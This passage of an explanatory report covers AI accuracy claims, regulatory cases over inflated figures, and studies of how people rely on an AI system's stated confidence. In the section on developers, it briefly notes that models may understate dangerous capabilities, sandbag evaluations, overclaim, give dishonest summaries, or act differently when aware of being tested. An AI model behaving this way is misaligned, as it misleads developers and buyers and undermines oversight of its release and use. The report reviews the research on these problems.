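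The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to state each system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions for use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. For most high-risk systems, makers also check for themselves that they have met the Act's requirements. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the maker has followed recognised standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment, which for most diagnostic software involves an outside body.

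These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 put these dates back to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Buyers can use a declared accuracy figure even if nobody outside the company has checked it, by comparing it with local results and complaining if the two don't match. But they can't tell from it whether the system's stated confidence is useful in a single case.

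### When outsiders check the figures

The software company Epic sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 when they checked it on 38,455 hospital stays.

Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when the study found that it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis at the alert threshold examined. It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

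Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. Choosing a better threshold would have changed the number of missed patients and false alarms, but not the AUROC. The two sides had also defined sepsis differently. So Epic's figure may have been accurate for the definition and hospitals Epic used, but a hospital elsewhere would still have been wrong to rely on it.

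In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, took action against Workado, an American company that had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text, hardly better than chance. It also alleged that Workado had promoted the tool for all sorts of writing although its developers had trained it to classify academic texts. The settlement bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence.

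The Texas attorney general brought a similar case against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In a settlement announced in September 2024, it agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them, or to have an independent auditor support them. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure.

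By the zero-failure formula, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors to show a severe-error rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. A buyer who sees such a low rate claimed should therefore ask how many summaries people checked and who decided which errors were severe.

In both cases the company made the claim. If its model had made the same claim in a chat with a customer, the company probably couldn't have avoided liability by blaming the model. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal decided a similar case, in which Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

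A buyer may be entitled to compensation if a model's statement about itself is false, but that protection doesn't make the statement any more likely to be true. Compensation also comes after the harm, and only if somebody discovers the error.

### What developers do with a model's word

AI developers have more experience with their models than any buyer, and their release documents mostly treat a model's statements about itself as behaviour to measure. Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, for example, report dishonest summaries and overclaiming as faults. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states to learn how often awareness of being tested affected the model's choices.

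Developers sometimes publish what a model reports about itself. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described interviews about the model's preferences and possible experiences. Eleos AI Research, the outside organisation that conducted them, warned that a model's answers to such questions are not enough to establish what the model is like.

A release decision also changes which self-reports deserve suspicion. A buyer worries that a model will overstate its abilities. A developer checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon has to worry that it will understate them, because "I can't do that" would favour release. A model might also underperform on purpose in such a test, which researchers call sandbagging. An unprompted claim that it could complete a dangerous task gives the developer a good reason to look further.

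### The case for relying on the maker

Independent testing takes time and money, and there are serious arguments for doing less of it. Hegseth has told the armed forces, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The idea is that a soldier who waits years for a well-tested weapon has to fight with an older one in the meantime. According to Hegseth's order, the cuts at the testing office would save \$300 million a year. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who want much more evaluation, think the Pentagon has removed many barriers that should have gone sooner.

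Delay matters more for AI than for most equipment. If testers need a year and the maker releases a new model every few months, their report will cover a model that has already been replaced. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon revise its policies so that testers are involved from the start and test in repeated rounds, with continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. According to the Pentagon's guidebook, task-based certification can also be slow and expensive, because testers have to build realistic scenarios and find experts to judge the results.

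For a narrow task, though, a test needn't take long. The 299 slides needed to test a claim of 99% accuracy would take a pathologist about 25 hours at five minutes each. Testing a claim of 99.9% would take about 250 hours, which two pathologists could manage in just over three weeks. Both tests would fit within the Pentagon's 30 days. A test with aircraft and crews would take longer than that, and so would a test of everything a general-purpose model can do.

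Another argument is that makers understand their systems better than outside testers do. Makers know which data they used and where earlier versions failed, which an outside tester may spend weeks rediscovering. Testers can have limited knowledge, as DOT&E staff told GAO. They can also be wrong about the ground truth, and then a good system fails the test.

Testers can be independent of the developer and still learn from it. Under the Department of Defense's manual, they seek access through the contract to the developer's training data, models and methods, in enough detail to check its reported results. The developer can suggest where the system is likely to fail, as long as it doesn't choose the final test cases or mark the answers. It has more reason to disclose some weaknesses than others, so testers also need their own cases.

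A buyer with little money could let the maker do most of the testing and then audit the results. Suppose a maker reports grades for 3,000 slides. If the laboratory picks 59 at random, has its own pathologists diagnose them, and finds that the maker marked every one correctly, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the maker's marks are right. This audit takes about five hours and would expose a careless or dishonest answer key. But it can't show that the maker's slides resemble the laboratory's, and a mismatch of that kind seems to be why Epic's figures misled hospitals. To rule that out, the laboratory has to test the program on slides from its own patients.

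## What happens when operators rely on a system's stated confidence?

Testing a program on the laboratory's own slides still leaves out the pathologist, who in daily work sees the program's grade and stated confidence and then decides whether to accept the grade. She relies on the program appropriately if she accepts its correct grades and overrules its wrong ones. Overreliance means accepting wrong grades she could have corrected, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones.

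A confidence display can lead an operator to rely on a program appropriately, too much or too little. Suppose she would grade a certain kind of difficult slide correctly 80% of the time on her own. If the program shows 95% confidence and is right that often, deferring to it improves her accuracy. If it shows 95% but is right only 60% of the time, the display leads her to replace her own judgement with a less reliable one. If it shows 60% but is right 90% of the time, she will probably trust herself and make more mistakes than if she had deferred to it.

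### What people read into an explanation

Chatbots usually show no percentage, so users have to judge an answer by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities and did not show participants, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60.

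Other participants saw explanations altered to open with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", followed by long, short or no further text. People's estimates rose with the confidence of the phrase, but also with the length of the text. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and the phrase.

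Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But when people answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they were no more accurate than before. Most knew little about the subjects. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

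A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who can find a better one. A pathologist can look at the slide again, so she may gain more from honest wording than these participants did. But a long, fluent report may also make her trust a grade more than it deserves.

### Accurate percentages and misleading ones

Pilots have other options when an aid's advice is doubtful. In a 2006 simulator experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, 30 instructor pilots used an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its continually updated confidence. Those who saw the aid's confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice and were better at judging the aid's accuracy.

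*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a similar benefit in a much larger experiment. About 2,000 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and were paid for accuracy. For some statements, they also saw GPT-4o's probability that the statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated against known answers. People were right 68.9% of the time without this probability and 72.3% with it.

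However, they would have done better still, at 73.3%, by following GPT-4o every time. They relied too little on a well-calibrated display, giving their own findings too much weight and departing from the model even when it was confident. They also made less effort when it was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the display showed 100% than when it showed 50%.

Miscalibrated percentages reduce the benefit. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people name the city in a photograph from three choices. Participants guessed, saw an AI system's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The system was always right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence differed between groups:

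| Average stated confidence | How often people adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy over first guesses | Noticed the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | Not applicable |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

All three groups gained from the advice, but the gain was about 40% smaller when the system overstated or understated its confidence by ten points. People followed wrong advice too often when the system was overconfident and rejected right advice too often when it was underconfident.

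Warning people about a system's miscalibration did not improve their final results in a second experiment by Li and colleagues, with another 126 people. The researchers told participants whether the system was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three quarters then recognised the miscalibration, but they also lost trust in the system's answers, including the right ones. A laboratory that knows its program is overconfident should therefore correct the percentages before showing them to pathologists.

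People can learn to correct for misleading confidence under favourable conditions. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI system's answer was right, using only its stated confidence, and were told the truth immediately after each judgement. With an overconfident system, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. With a system that was more confident when wrong than when right, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never really learned to treat high confidence as a sign of error.

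Pathologists rarely get such quick feedback, because the truth about a biopsy may emerge months later or not at all. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions drifted towards the AI system's stated confidence, and that the effect continued when they worked alone again. Immediate feedback weakened the effect. An overconfident program could therefore make a pathologist surer of her own grades without making them more accurate. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested calibrating people's self-confidence first. They then used the AI system's confidence more rationally, but their reliance on the system became more appropriate only in some respects.

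### Experts who meet wrong advice

Even specialists sometimes misjudge when to overrule a machine. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) gave 28 clinicians breast ultrasound images and suggestions from a system that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores raised the clinicians' trust and lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while low scores made them slower and more cautious. The study was small, and the clinicians worked through the different displays in a set order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

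Larger studies of skin doctors measured both kinds of error separately. One rate is how often doctors switched when they were wrong at first and the system was right. The other is how often they held firm when they were right and the system was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians with a language model that cited medical sources. The table compares these physicians with the dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

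| | Switched to right advice | Held firm against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 64.3% (110 of 171) | 64.6% (31 of 48) |
| *Psychological Factors* | 10.0% (139 of 1,384) | 85.6% (487 of 569) |

The second group mostly ignored the system, which protected them from its mistakes but gave them almost no benefit. The physicians in the first group improved from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

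In 15 of those 23 cases, the physician thought that a citation supported the system's wrong answer. Citations work rather like a statement of high confidence, and on average they were a useful signal. The model was right on 92.9% of questions when most raters thought that at least one citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians who had been right kept their answer in only 8 cases and changed it in those 15. When it seemed to have none, they kept their answer in 23 cases and changed it in two. The researchers didn't assign the support at random, so the questions with apparent support may also have been harder. Still, as with the mislabelled carcinoma, a signal that is usually right does most harm when it accompanies a wrong answer.

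Experience seems to offer operators some protection against a system's wrong estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents assessed breast images with AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. An advanced resident's odds of following a wrong estimate were about one eleventh of a beginner's.

Military operators may have only seconds to decide. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own side's or an enemy's. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Cadets changed their answers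 in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as tested and 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing testing. Civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both conditions, 11.7% and 11.4%.

On the easier pictures, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. Military training may explain the gap, but so may greater familiarity with AI, since the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The advice was also right or wrong at random, however the adviser was described. Paying attention to the adviser's testing record therefore didn't help the cadets, though it usually would in real service.

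Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The number of trials matches the total number of easy trials with AI advice, so this figure probably includes people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. That makes it weak evidence of underreliance.

### Letting the machine choose what the person sees

Confidence gating demands more trust than a display does. A pathologist who sees 99% beside a grade can still look at the slide and disagree. If the program acts alone on such slides, she never sees them. (Overreliance can turn a display into a gate: if she accepts every high-confidence grade without looking, the result is the same.)

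Suppose the program grades 1,000 slides and gets 100 wrong. The laboratory sends the 200 with the lowest confidence to the pathologist, who catches nine in ten of the errors among them and adds none.

| | Confidence separates errors well | Confidence carries no information |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 200 slides she sees | 80 | About 20 |
| Errors among the 800 she doesn't see | 20 | About 80 |
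| Error rate among those 800 | 2.5% | 10% |
| Errors left after her review | 28 | 82 |

In the right-hand column, the laboratory would do just as well to choose 200 slides at random. A program that states the same confidence for nearly every answer, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on Oliveira's factual questions, would give nearly the same result. If the program is more confident when it is wrong, the gate is worse than a random choice.

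The pathologist's own experience may mislead her about which gate she has. If the gate is good, she overrules four in ten of the grades she reviews and may conclude that the program is poor. She overrules only one in ten with a useless gate and may be satisfied, even though the 80 errors that matter most are among the grades she doesn't review.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* shows that using a system's confidence to decide which cases to leave to people can work well. Agarwal and colleagues let GPT-4o decide alone when its probability that a statement was true was below 33% or above 69%, and left the rest to people, who saw its estimate. Accuracy was 74.9%, higher than when GPT-4o judged every statement alone or when people judged every statement with its estimate shown. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74.7%, when the estimate was hidden from people, so nearly all the benefit came from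 dividing the work.

The conditions favoured the gate because the researchers had calibrated the confidence on statements from the same database and counted every error equally. The thresholds were also low because people seldom did better than the program on the automated statements. A laboratory where pathologists are usually right and a missed tumour is much worse than a needless review would let the program act alone far less often.

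The usefulness of confidence also depends on the type of task. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, a small study from 2026, examined 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Confidence was a useful guide to which answers needed review on structured questions (school mathematics, exam subjects and common misconceptions), but it had little value on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Coding agents also assessed themselves poorly in the experiments by Barkan, Kaddour and their colleagues.

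The study tested only two models on four sets of tasks, so its results don't establish how newer systems would perform. Its author considers the difference between tasks more reliable than the exact figures, and treats a comparison with repeated answers, which covered only 110 decisions, as exploratory. The result is a reason for a laboratory to test the gate separately for each job, since confidence that works for sorting biopsy grades may be useless for deciding which of an agent's work reports to check. Hospitals that let software sign off normal X-rays also need to find out whether its confidence is useful for each new kind of image.

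### Testing the person and the program together

A buyer can't predict how well an operator and an AI system will perform together from how each scores alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. In the third, AI assistance improved diagnosis. Doctors with AI did not reliably beat the AI system alone in either the second or the third trial.

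The acceptance test should therefore measure how the pathologists and the program perform together, with the confidence display on and off. The program's grade should be visible in both conditions, so that the comparison shows only the effect of the percentages. The laboratory should also record how the pathologists and the program each perform alone. Each pathologist can read some slides in each condition, in random order, so that a difference in skill between groups doesn't affect the result.

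*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a similar trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI assistance. Assistance improved their accuracy whether the model's confidence was high or low. But the displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). With so few errors, average accuracy can rise even if pathologists accept nearly every wrong prediction, so the researchers also examined the wrong predictions separately.

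Suppose a laboratory gets these results on 1,000 slides:

| | Right final grades where the program was right (900 slides) | Right final grades where the program was wrong (100 slides) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence hidden | 860 | 60 | 92% |
| Confidence shown | 890 | 40 | 93% |

The display raises overall accuracy by one point. With it, the pathologists wrongly change 30 fewer correct grades but miss 20 more of the program's errors. If wrongly changing a grade usually means an extra test and missing an error may mean an untreated cancer, the laboratory could reasonably prefer the first row. It should decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake before it sees the results.

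The test needs enough program errors to measure this, including some made with high confidence. But pathologists who met an error on every third slide would become wary, and the test would underestimate how much they will rely on the program in ordinary use. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people follow wrong advice more often when a system has been consistently accurate. It is better to keep errors about as rare as they will be in service and read more slides. Junior staff should take part if they will use the program.

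If the laboratory plans to use a gate, it has to run the test with the gate in place and have experts check a random sample of the slides that the pathologists never saw. The pair's score should cover all 1,000 slides, not just the 200 that the pathologists reviewed.

These measurements could also go into the contract. Kelly (2026) proposes in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* that makers promise a certain level of calibration, health systems verify it, and a material rise in calibration error lead to recalibration or even suspension. The proposed metrics cover only the program's output. A laboratory could add the combined accuracy of pathologist and program and the share of the program's errors that its pathologists catch, and measure both again whenever the display changes.

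If the program's grades are good but the pathologists catch fewer errors when they can see its confidence percentages, the laboratory can accept the program and hide the percentages from them. It could still use the percentages to choose which slides to audit.
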